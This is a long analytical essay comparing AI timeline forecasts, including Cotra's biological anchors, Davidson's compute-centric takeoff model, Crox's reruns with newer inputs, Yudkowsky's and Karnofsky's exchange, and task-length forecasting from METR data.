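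By mid-2030, growth by a factor of 10.7 a year has raised training compute by 10.3 orders of magnitude. That already meets the lowest requirement, so the slowdown doesn't affect its date. Compute must still grow by 1.7 orders of magnitude to meet the middle requirement and by 5.3 to meet the highest, and each order of magnitude now takes two and a half years instead of one. The slowdown therefore delays the middle date by less than three years and the last date by eight. If growth fell to a factor of 1.5 a year, the middle date would move to 2040 and the last to 2060.

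A forecaster who expects such a slowdown needs to know the requirement more accurately than one who expects steady growth. The slowdown also makes the forecast lopsided, with a good deal of probability in the next few years and a long tail after that.

### Cotra moves from 2050 to 2040

In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and she gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median to about 2040 and the 15% point to 2030. It also gave a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050, so the probability rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one a year over the next decade. One reader objected that this drop in the yearly rate was too steep, since nobody can be sure when growth will level off.

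Cotra's ten-year change was large, equal to 5.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute at 3.6-fold growth a year. She listed about five reasons for it, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Her 2020 report had assumed that the compute needed for a given result halves roughly every two to three years. In a comment on her 2022 post, a reader asked whether she still thought so, given newer data suggesting that it halves every year.

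One correction would make the date later. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that training data should grow in direct proportion to a model's parameters, faster than Cotra had assumed. At 30 tokens per parameter, a ratio another reader took from the study, her example model with 3e14 parameters would need about 14 times as much data as she had estimated. By itself, that would delay the date by two years if training compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

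Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, accepted Cotra's framework but put the training compute requirement a few orders of magnitude lower than she did. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a discussion with Cotra, he explains that he trusts the comparison with the brain less and expects that training mostly on short tasks, with a little on long ones, will be enough. He recalls that when he replaced the inputs in her spreadsheet with his own estimates, the median was around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters probably start with an intuition and choose inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

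### Davidson adds AI's help with research

Cotra's model treats progress in chips and algorithms as steady. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy makes both depend on the money and labour spent on research, some of which AI can supply as labour. In his model, as AI automates more tasks, research speeds up and investment rises, which leads to larger training runs and more automation.

Davidson forecasts AGI, which he defines as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. His best guess is that training it would take 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

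Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) also estimates the effective FLOP gap, which is the difference in effective compute between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson puts the gap at four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. He gives evidence for both a small gap and a large one. A human brain has only about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and tripling the size of a model takes about ten times as much training compute, so the gap could be as small as one order of magnitude if chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of human tasks. But the gap could be large because machines can be very good at some tasks and poor at others. People have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, much of it in farming,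 with methods that bring them no closer to automating all of it.

In a simple version of the model where AI doesn't help, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Growth slows to 0.4 once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. The average is about 0.5, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. Adding other bottlenecks raises this to 12 years, and letting AI help with research and raise economic output cuts it to five. When Davidson draws the inputs at random from ranges he considers plausible, the median is about three years, and the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

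Davidson's model gives a median date for AGI of 2043 when it uses Cotra's distribution of compute requirements, compared with 2053 in her own model. Alexander attributes the difference to AI helping to improve itself, but Open Philanthropy gives two further reasons. Davidson allows for more spending on the largest training run, and he takes into account that developers could use their huge stock of chips to run many copies of a weaker model or let it work for longer on each problem. He thinks the second factor alone could easily bring AGI forward by five years if the requirement is 1e36 FLOP.

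The compute requirement also affects how fast the last stage goes. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives a 25% chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under a year. If the requirement were 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, he would give 40%. A lower requirement leaves less room for a large gap between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and for 100%. Developers would also reach it while using a small share of the world's chips, so they could quickly increase their share.

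### When harder tasks bring investment forward

If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks makes AGI arrive earlier in Davidson's model. This is because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research. When Davidson shortens the time between 20% and 100% by two years, AGI arrives three years later than it otherwise would.

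The main criticism of the model is that such results may come from how Davidson built it and not from anything known about AI. The model sets the requirements for easy tasks by working down from the requirement for AGI, using the same gap. For 5% of tasks, the formula is:

requirement for 5% = requirement for AGI ÷ gap^(9.5/7)

If AGI takes 1e36 FLOP and the gap between AGI and AI that can do 20% of tasks is a factor of 1e4, as Davidson estimates, AI that can do 5% of tasks takes about 4e30 FLOP. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson estimates, but leaves the estimate for 20% at 1e32. The requirement for AGI rises to 1e39 and the gap to 1e7, while the requirement for 5% falls by a factor of about 12, to 3e29, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the easy tasks.

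The change affects the dates because Davidson assumes that investors will rush into AI once it can do 6% of tasks. In this example, AI reaches that level about two and a half years earlier. A critic who found the problem rewrote the formula so that easy tasks no longer depended on hard ones. With this version, going from 20% to 100% of tasks took 11 years instead of 8.6 in the same example.

The broader objection still applies after the formula is corrected. Changing one input at a time shows how the model behaves, but in the real world the inputs may change together. For example, if a shortage of good data made the last tasks hard to automate, investors might lose interest, and AGI could come later even though its compute requirement was low. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* accepts the cycle of investment, automation and research but offers five arguments for later dates.

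### Crox changes two inputs

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer figures. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, a single run gives 2040 as the date for full automation of the economy. Crox changed the growth rates and the requirement, first separately and then together.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original figures | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates, original requirement | late 2034 |
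| Original growth rates, lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox used Epoch AI's estimates that each year training compute grows four- to fivefold and algorithms improve threefold. Together, these imply that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model.

The lower requirement is Crox's own judgement. He estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and considered any figure from 1% to 10% reasonable. His evidence included a METR test on which those models did about as well as human researchers working for roughly four hours. He put the models' effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP, measured using 2022 algorithms, partly by guessing the sizes of two of them from their developers' prices. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about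 six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, Crox arrived at a requirement of 2e32 FLOP, 5,000 times lower than 1e36.

Crox calls the result fairly robust to the 2.5% guess. That is true with Davidson's curve, where going from 1% to 10% of tasks takes only about one order of magnitude more compute, or one year at 12-fold annual growth. But the critic objected to that part of the curve. If the share of tasks instead rose by a constant factor with each order of magnitude, going from 1% to 10% would take three orders of magnitude, and choosing 10% rather than 1% would move the forecast date by almost three years.

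The basic formula roughly reproduces one of the shifts in the table. Lowering the requirement 5,000-fold, or by 3.7 orders of magnitude, saves nine years in the formula if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and the model's forecast date moved by eight. At 12-fold growth a year, the formula gives only three and a half years, but the model's date moved by six. This is probably because Davidson limits the share of the world's AI computing that developers can use for training to 10%. Under his original settings, physical compute grows by only about 25% a year after 2029. Faster early growth reaches the limit sooner, so most of the growth needed to meet a high requirement happens in the slow period.

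Crox then built three scenarios outside the model, so that he could vary several inputs at once and make growth slow down gradually.

| Scenario | Share of AI research tasks automated in 2024 | Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | Continues at current rates | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Slows gradually | 2027–28 |
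| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Physical compute slows to 1.5 a year, algorithms improve by 1.5 | About 2035 |

The mean date is 2030, the figure people usually quote. The aggressive scenario now looks wrong, because the best models of November 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and fully automating the economy would require much more.

### Was algorithmic progress the error?

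Alexander asks why Cotra's date was about twenty years too late when so many of her assumptions proved right. He finds that she and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but ignored that training runs were getting longer. He thinks their big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on the others. She assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured because she thought a transformative model would be harder to optimise than a simple benchmark.

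The growth factors in Alexander's essay differ from Crox's, which affects how much of the error comes from algorithms. Figures marked with an asterisk are derived from the others in the same row.

| | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, according to Alexander | 2.8* | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Expected, according to Crox | 2.0* | 1.24 | 2.5 |
| Observed, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
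| Observed, according to Crox | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The two observed totals, 10.7 and 12 times a year, differ only in their estimates of growth in physical compute. Alexander multiplies separate trends for spending, price and the length of training runs, while Crox takes the lower end of Epoch AI's direct estimate of four to five times a year. For a requirement twelve orders of magnitude away, the choice between the two totals moves the date by only half a year.

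The gap between 3.6 and 2.5 is more serious, since it moves the same date by more than eight years. Crox's 2.5 describes the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model. Alexander applies 3.6 to both Cotra and Davidson without showing how he got it. A single number can't describe either forecast well, because growth changes over time in both. In Davidson's simple model, for example, it slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. Alexander's 3.6 may also be a mistake, because he gives the same figure for the observed growth in physical compute.

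On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in Alexander's figures but only a little over half in Crox's. Crox's figures therefore suggest that Davidson also badly underestimated growth in physical compute.

The larger problem is Alexander's claim that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Those numbers alone gave late 2034. Crox got 2028 from the model, and 2030 as the mean of his scenarios, only by also lowering the requirement, based on his guess about what AI could do in 2024. Together, the two changes moved the model's date about eleven years, from 2040 to late 2028. Faster growth accounts for about five of those years if he changes it first and about three if he changes it second. The lower requirement accounts for the rest, so it mattered at least as much as faster growth in this model.

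Alexander also thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. The basic formula seems to support this, since raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3 a year shortens a 22-year wait to 13 years. But Cotra also limited how far better algorithms could reduce each requirement. For the medium-horizon anchor, the limit was three orders of magnitude, from 3e34 to 3e31 FLOP. At threefold progress a year, algorithms would have reached that limit in 2026, and only physical compute would have grown after that. With physical growth of 2.8 a year, the anchor's date moves from 2040 to 2038. Removing the limit as well moves it to 2032. The limit was as important as the rate, at least for this anchor.

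Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Training compute would take almost 13 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, and about seven years at 10.7-fold. The anchors therefore matter more than Alexander suggests when he writes that the choice of horizon hardly registers over twelve orders of magnitude.

### Why algorithmic progress counts twice

Alexander is right that algorithmic progress deserved more attention, partly because it affects both terms of the formula. A higher rate of progress means that effective compute will grow faster and that today's models are already closer to the required level.

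The next table starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025 and converts it into the FLOP needed for the same performance with 2020 algorithms. It uses Cotra's medium-horizon requirement of 3e34 FLOP and assumes physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Grok 4's effective compute | Orders of magnitude remaining | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
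| 1.3 | 1.9e27 | 7.2 | 2036 |
| 1.7 | 7.1e27 | 6.6 | 2033 |
| 3 | 1.2e29 | 5.4 | 2030 |
| 6 | 3.9e30 | 3.9 | 2028 |

The last three rates are within the range of published estimates, and the first is close to what Cotra assumed. The dates would be later if growth slowed before 2030 or if gains measured on today's benchmarks didn't carry over to a transformative model. The estimate of Grok 4's training compute matters less, because the date in the third row would be only one year later if the true figure were 5e25 FLOP instead of 5e26.

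Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified this weakness in Cotra's model before Alexander did. He thought that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, and that her forecast was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and for the fall in the price of compute. Almost all the uncertainty she modelled was in how much compute would be required. Using a range of growth rates would have made early dates more probable. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that is now a typical median forecast.

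Some later forecasts don't base the compute requirement on biology. AI Futures Project's original forecasting model predicts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group estimates the effective compute this requires by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, so a new estimate of the brain's speed would not change the requirement. In August 2026, the group reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier.

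## Is the brain a sound guide to what AI needs?

Faster growth rates bring Cotra's dates forward, but they don't show whether her calculation should use a biological quantity at all. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we can infer almost nothing from the brain's computation about when people will build AGI. He presents the argument through imagined conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and other forecasters.

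### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but this doesn't tell us how much power AGI will need or when it will arrive, because brains and chips use energy too differently. Yudkowsky expects AGI to differ just as much from the brain in how it uses computation. He thinks comparing their operations seems more reasonable than comparing their power use only because we know less about how each uses operations.

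The analogy between compute and power overlooks that more training compute has generally produced better models, while using more power for the same arithmetic doesn't improve them. Compute is therefore a sensible thing to measure, but this doesn't show how much is enough to match a person. Forecasters take that number from the brain, and Yudkowsky's objection to doing so still needs an answer.

He thinks when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot computing power, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how the requirement falls as knowledge grows. Either gap can ruin a forecast, even one that uses a careful estimate of the brain's speed.

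Yudkowsky does conclude from the brain, with confidence, that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind as capable as a person's with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to use. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can't do many steps in sequence and has to work in parallel. A fast serial computer can imitate a parallel one by taking its steps in turn, but a parallel computer can't generally imitate a fast serial one. Exact circuits can also imitate noisy ones more efficiently than the reverse.

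Carlsmith also leans towards a lower figure, so he and Yudkowsky roughly agree that a computer as fast as the brain would be more than fast enough to run AGI with ideal software. Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows when such software will exist.

### Cheaper methods

Yudkowsky recalls a forecaster who calculated, in about 2006, that AGI would take around 1e43 operations, the total for all brains before modern humans. Yudkowsky dismissed the figure at once. He hadn't foreseen that developers would train large networks by gradient descent, but he expected them to find a method that needed less computation than rerunning evolution, because knowledge accumulates and people look for more efficient methods. He likewise expects them to find a method that needs less computation than training Cotra's network with 3e14 parameters. He finds her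 allowance for better algorithms inadequate because he expects a different method rather than a faster version of the same one.

Yudkowsky tests this allowance for algorithmic progress against past results. If the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, developers limited to techniques from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 model, with about twice the compute. They could also have matched AlphaGo, which played Go at a professional level, with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times the compute. He finds neither claim believable. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support his doubt about GPT-2, since even in small runs LSTMs needed far more than twice the compute of transformers.

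Yudkowsky's example of a possible cheaper method was mixture-of-experts, although he didn't expect it to succeed. He wrote that even a modest change of this kind would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut costs by more than half in two years. Mixture-of-experts did succeed, but it may only halve the compute an ordinary transformer needs. Most estimates of total algorithmic progress are still well above his threshold, so by his standard Cotra's calculation is obsolete. A forecaster can fix it by changing one input, so the problem is more with her numbers than her method.

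Yudkowsky suggests that people who insist on using biology imagine the compute needed for AI falling over time from that of all evolution towards that of a single brain. By his reckoning, gradient descent has already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. He still considers both figures bad anchors. To consider how far progress could go, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

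### Karnofsky's upper bound

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous network, without claiming that they would build it that way. She reasoned that by then somebody would probably have used that method or a cheaper one. Karnofsky therefore reads her estimate as a soft upper bound, meaning that transformative AI will probably arrive by about that date and may well arrive sooner.

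Cotra herself expected her model to err in both directions. In passages Karnofsky quotes, she thought it would overstate the chances in early years such as 2025, when developers might have the compute but lack the datasets or the testing. She expected it to understate them in distant years such as 2075, by which time developers would probably have found another route. She treated the overall result as "a rough central estimate". Yudkowsky had objected to using a biological figure as the middle of a distribution, so his criticism does apply to how she used it.

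The upper bound holds only if a scaled-up network would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He guessed that a GPT model enlarged to the size Cotra calculated would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to the existing design was a strong candidate, given decades of further innovation.

Results since then favour Karnofsky. OpenAI's recent base models predict the company's test text clearly better than GPT-4 did. The comparison is imperfect because Yudkowsky was talking about the exact design and training methods of 2021, and OpenAI may have changed both. No known model comes near 3e14 parameters either.

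Yudkowsky also distrusts Cotra's date because it fits Platt's law, a half-joking generalisation from the writer Charles Platt that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts fit the law only loosely. His own median was 40 years away, and several people who had used the report had medians of 15 years or less.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about Moravec's record, which doesn't yet give much support to either of them. Moravec gave 2010 as the date for the hardware, and his date for strong AI itself is still to come. Yudkowsky treats a prediction of strong AI in 2010 as a failure of the method, while Karnofsky calls it impressively good for a forecast made decades ahead.

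In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky calls Cotra's method the best available way to produce a "best guess estimate", but considers it less trustworthy than simpler forecasts, such as models of how COVID-19 would spread. The method is complicated and has little history. He finds it most useful for people who assume that transformative AI is too remote to think about. If someone already expects it soon for other reasons, he doesn't think Cotra's report gives them an argument for changing their mind.

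### Does the answer come from hardware?

The upper bound also depends on compute continuing to grow. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's model rests mostly on the assumption that hardware will keep improving. If it improves for long enough, developers can eventually afford even something as wasteful as simulating evolution, and it hardly matters which anchor is right.

Cotra's model gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if hardware improves almost nine-million-fold, as she forecast. The chance falls to 52% if hardware improves only about 860-fold. With no hardware improvement, it is still 34%, thanks to better algorithms. Each tenfold improvement in hardware adds about six percentage points, which is unsurprising because the model's distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

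The objection matters more for the whole century than for the 10 to 20 years Open Philanthropy cared about most. Epoch AI's rates imply that rising budgets account for about three-quarters of recent growth in the largest training runs on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computing for about a quarter. Hardware will matter more once budgets stop rising so quickly.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth. He argues that if we assume hardware keeps improving, it is still useful to work out when there will be enough of it. But he thinks nostalgebraist was right to warn that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers its author has hardly examined. Alexander thinks the number that mattered most turned out to be algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist had mentioned almost as an aside.

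### Did capability follow compute?

Alexander thinks Cotra was mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress. He attributes AI's improvement since 2020 to the giant data centres companies built and to better methods, which multiplied the effect of that compute. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting something more like the invention of the aeroplane, which people could not build in 1900 but could in 1920. As of early 2026, Alexander saw no such change in AI.

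Training compute alone has been a poor guide to the capability of recent models, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 but probably used less of it. Effective compute tracks capability better, but partly by definition, because researchers count any improvement that training compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. The measure would clearly fail only if a new method achieved something that older methods couldn't match with any amount of compute. Researchers can describe any smaller advance as a multiplier on compute, so the measure's success is weaker evidence for Cotra's approach than Alexander suggests.

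Reasoning models are the best candidate for the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander notes that the length of the tasks AI can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when these models appeared. He doesn't think this amounts to a new paradigm, and he thinks the effect was probably too small to explain much of Cotra's error, since her forecast covered twelve orders of magnitude.

On the forum LessWrong, a critic of Alexander's essay disagrees. Training compute grew far less from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than between earlier generations. The critic attributes much of the recent speed-up to the extra compute that reasoning models use at inference, and considers this exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky was talking about. It altered how capability grows with training compute, which Cotra's forecast relied on, even if it may not feel like as big a change as the switch to transformers. A commenter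 replied that the gain was worth about two years of progress and can't be repeated indefinitely, because a model that reasons for long enough costs more than hiring a person.

Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute to reasoning methods. That is well above Yudkowsky's threshold of halving the compute needed in two years. But it is only one of Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude, or less than two years of growth at 3.6-fold a year. The two sides can therefore agree on the size of the saving and still disagree about whether it is large enough to matter.

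Alexander's view fits the technology better, because reasoning models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent. But the critic is right that training compute alone no longer describes what a system can do, since the same system can do more if it runs for longer. Davidson's 2023 forecasting model let developers use more running time to make up for less training compute, so compute-based forecasts can account for this.

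### Who was closer?

Yudkowsky argued that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. Alexander gives him credit for pointing to earlier dates, but thinks deep learning itself has progressed faster than Cotra expected and no replacement has appeared.

If AI arrives before Cotra's dates, that would support Yudkowsky's understanding of AI, but it wouldn't show that a brain estimate carries no information. Yudkowsky concedes in his essay that he can't easily call a biological estimate uninformative and also say, on its own terms, that it is too late. He instead argues that the estimate tells us very little, and separately that his own understanding of AI suggests Cotra's dates are too late.

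Alexander's critic declares Yudkowsky the winner, which is premature. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), an earlier review of the dispute, says Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and that Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. If transformative AI arrives after 2041, Cotra's median will have been closer than Yudkowsky's date.

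### Averaging the anchors

The same critic objects to combining several anchors when none has a sound basis. Combining rough estimates can work well if their errors are independent. Multiplying five quantities that are each wrong by about a factor of two typically gives an answer wrong by a factor of less than five, because some of the errors cancel out. Averaging can help in the same way. If six methods each have an independent error of two orders of magnitude, their average is typically off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude. But if all six are off by two orders of magnitude in the same direction, the average is off by that amount too.

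Cotra's anchors all assume that some quantity from biology indicates how much compute training takes. The critic objects that the evolution anchor includes the computation inside individual nematodes, which has no obvious bearing on how people evolved. In the critic's view, a method that produces such an anchor gives reason to doubt the others too.

Alexander argues in defence that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The critic compares this to an economist who forecasts ordinary growth but also gives a real chance to the Second Coming at one extreme and gifts of alien technology at the other. The critic argues that those extremes might cancel out, but nobody would trust the middle of the forecast.

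This is a little unfair to Cotra, who treated the anchors as rival hypotheses rather than averaging them to reduce noise. Combining them therefore made her distribution wider. That is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about which anchor is right, but it helps little if they are all wrong in the same direction.

Cotra's estimates of parameters, data and horizons seem to have moved the middle of her distribution only modestly from what the two biological extremes alone would give. Suppose a forecaster ignores the neural-network anchors and spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between one lifetime of brain computation, 1e24 FLOP, and all of evolution, 1e41 FLOP. The median is 3e32 FLOP, a hundredth of the 3e34 near the centre of Cotra's distribution. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that difference is less than four years.

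*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* falls between the two camps. It calls her report a big step towards modelling what drives AI progress, but doubts that the report's arguments should make us much more certain about timelines.

### Forecasting from the length of tasks

The AI Futures Project bases its requirement on METR's measurements of task length instead of biology. METR usually reports the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Forecasters choose the task length they think the AI in question would need to handle, then extend the trend to estimate when models will reach it. Because the AI Futures Project relates task length to effective compute, slower growth in compute also makes its forecast date later.

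According to Alexander, the group guessed that AI would need to handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously accelerate its own development. He estimated that the best models of early 2026 could handle tasks of almost one day. Going from one working day to three working weeks takes about four doublings, and going to three months takes about six. If task length doubles every four months, models would reach that range in 16 to 24 months. If it doubles every seven months, they would take 27 to 42.

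Forecasters can check this trend whenever a new model comes out, but they can't check Cotra's anchors directly until someone trains a transformative model. They still have to guess what task length would make a model transformative, just as Cotra had to guess the length of a data point. They also assume that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work, which Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks give reason to doubt. An employer would also want a success rate well above half.

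The trend may not stay steady either. Going from one month to two may require less new skill than going from one hour to two, because a person who can plan a month's work can often plan two. If the first doubling took four months, six doublings would take 24 months at a steady pace, 19 if each took 10% less time than the last, and 31 if each took 10% longer.

A brain estimate can still be used to check roughly whether a forecast of this kind is plausible. Suppose the trend in task length points to mid-2028. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4 and algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest run by then will have an effective compute of about 1.5e32 FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms. That is between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon medians, so the forecast is plausible by this check. But her distribution is so wide that a date ten years later could be plausible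 too.
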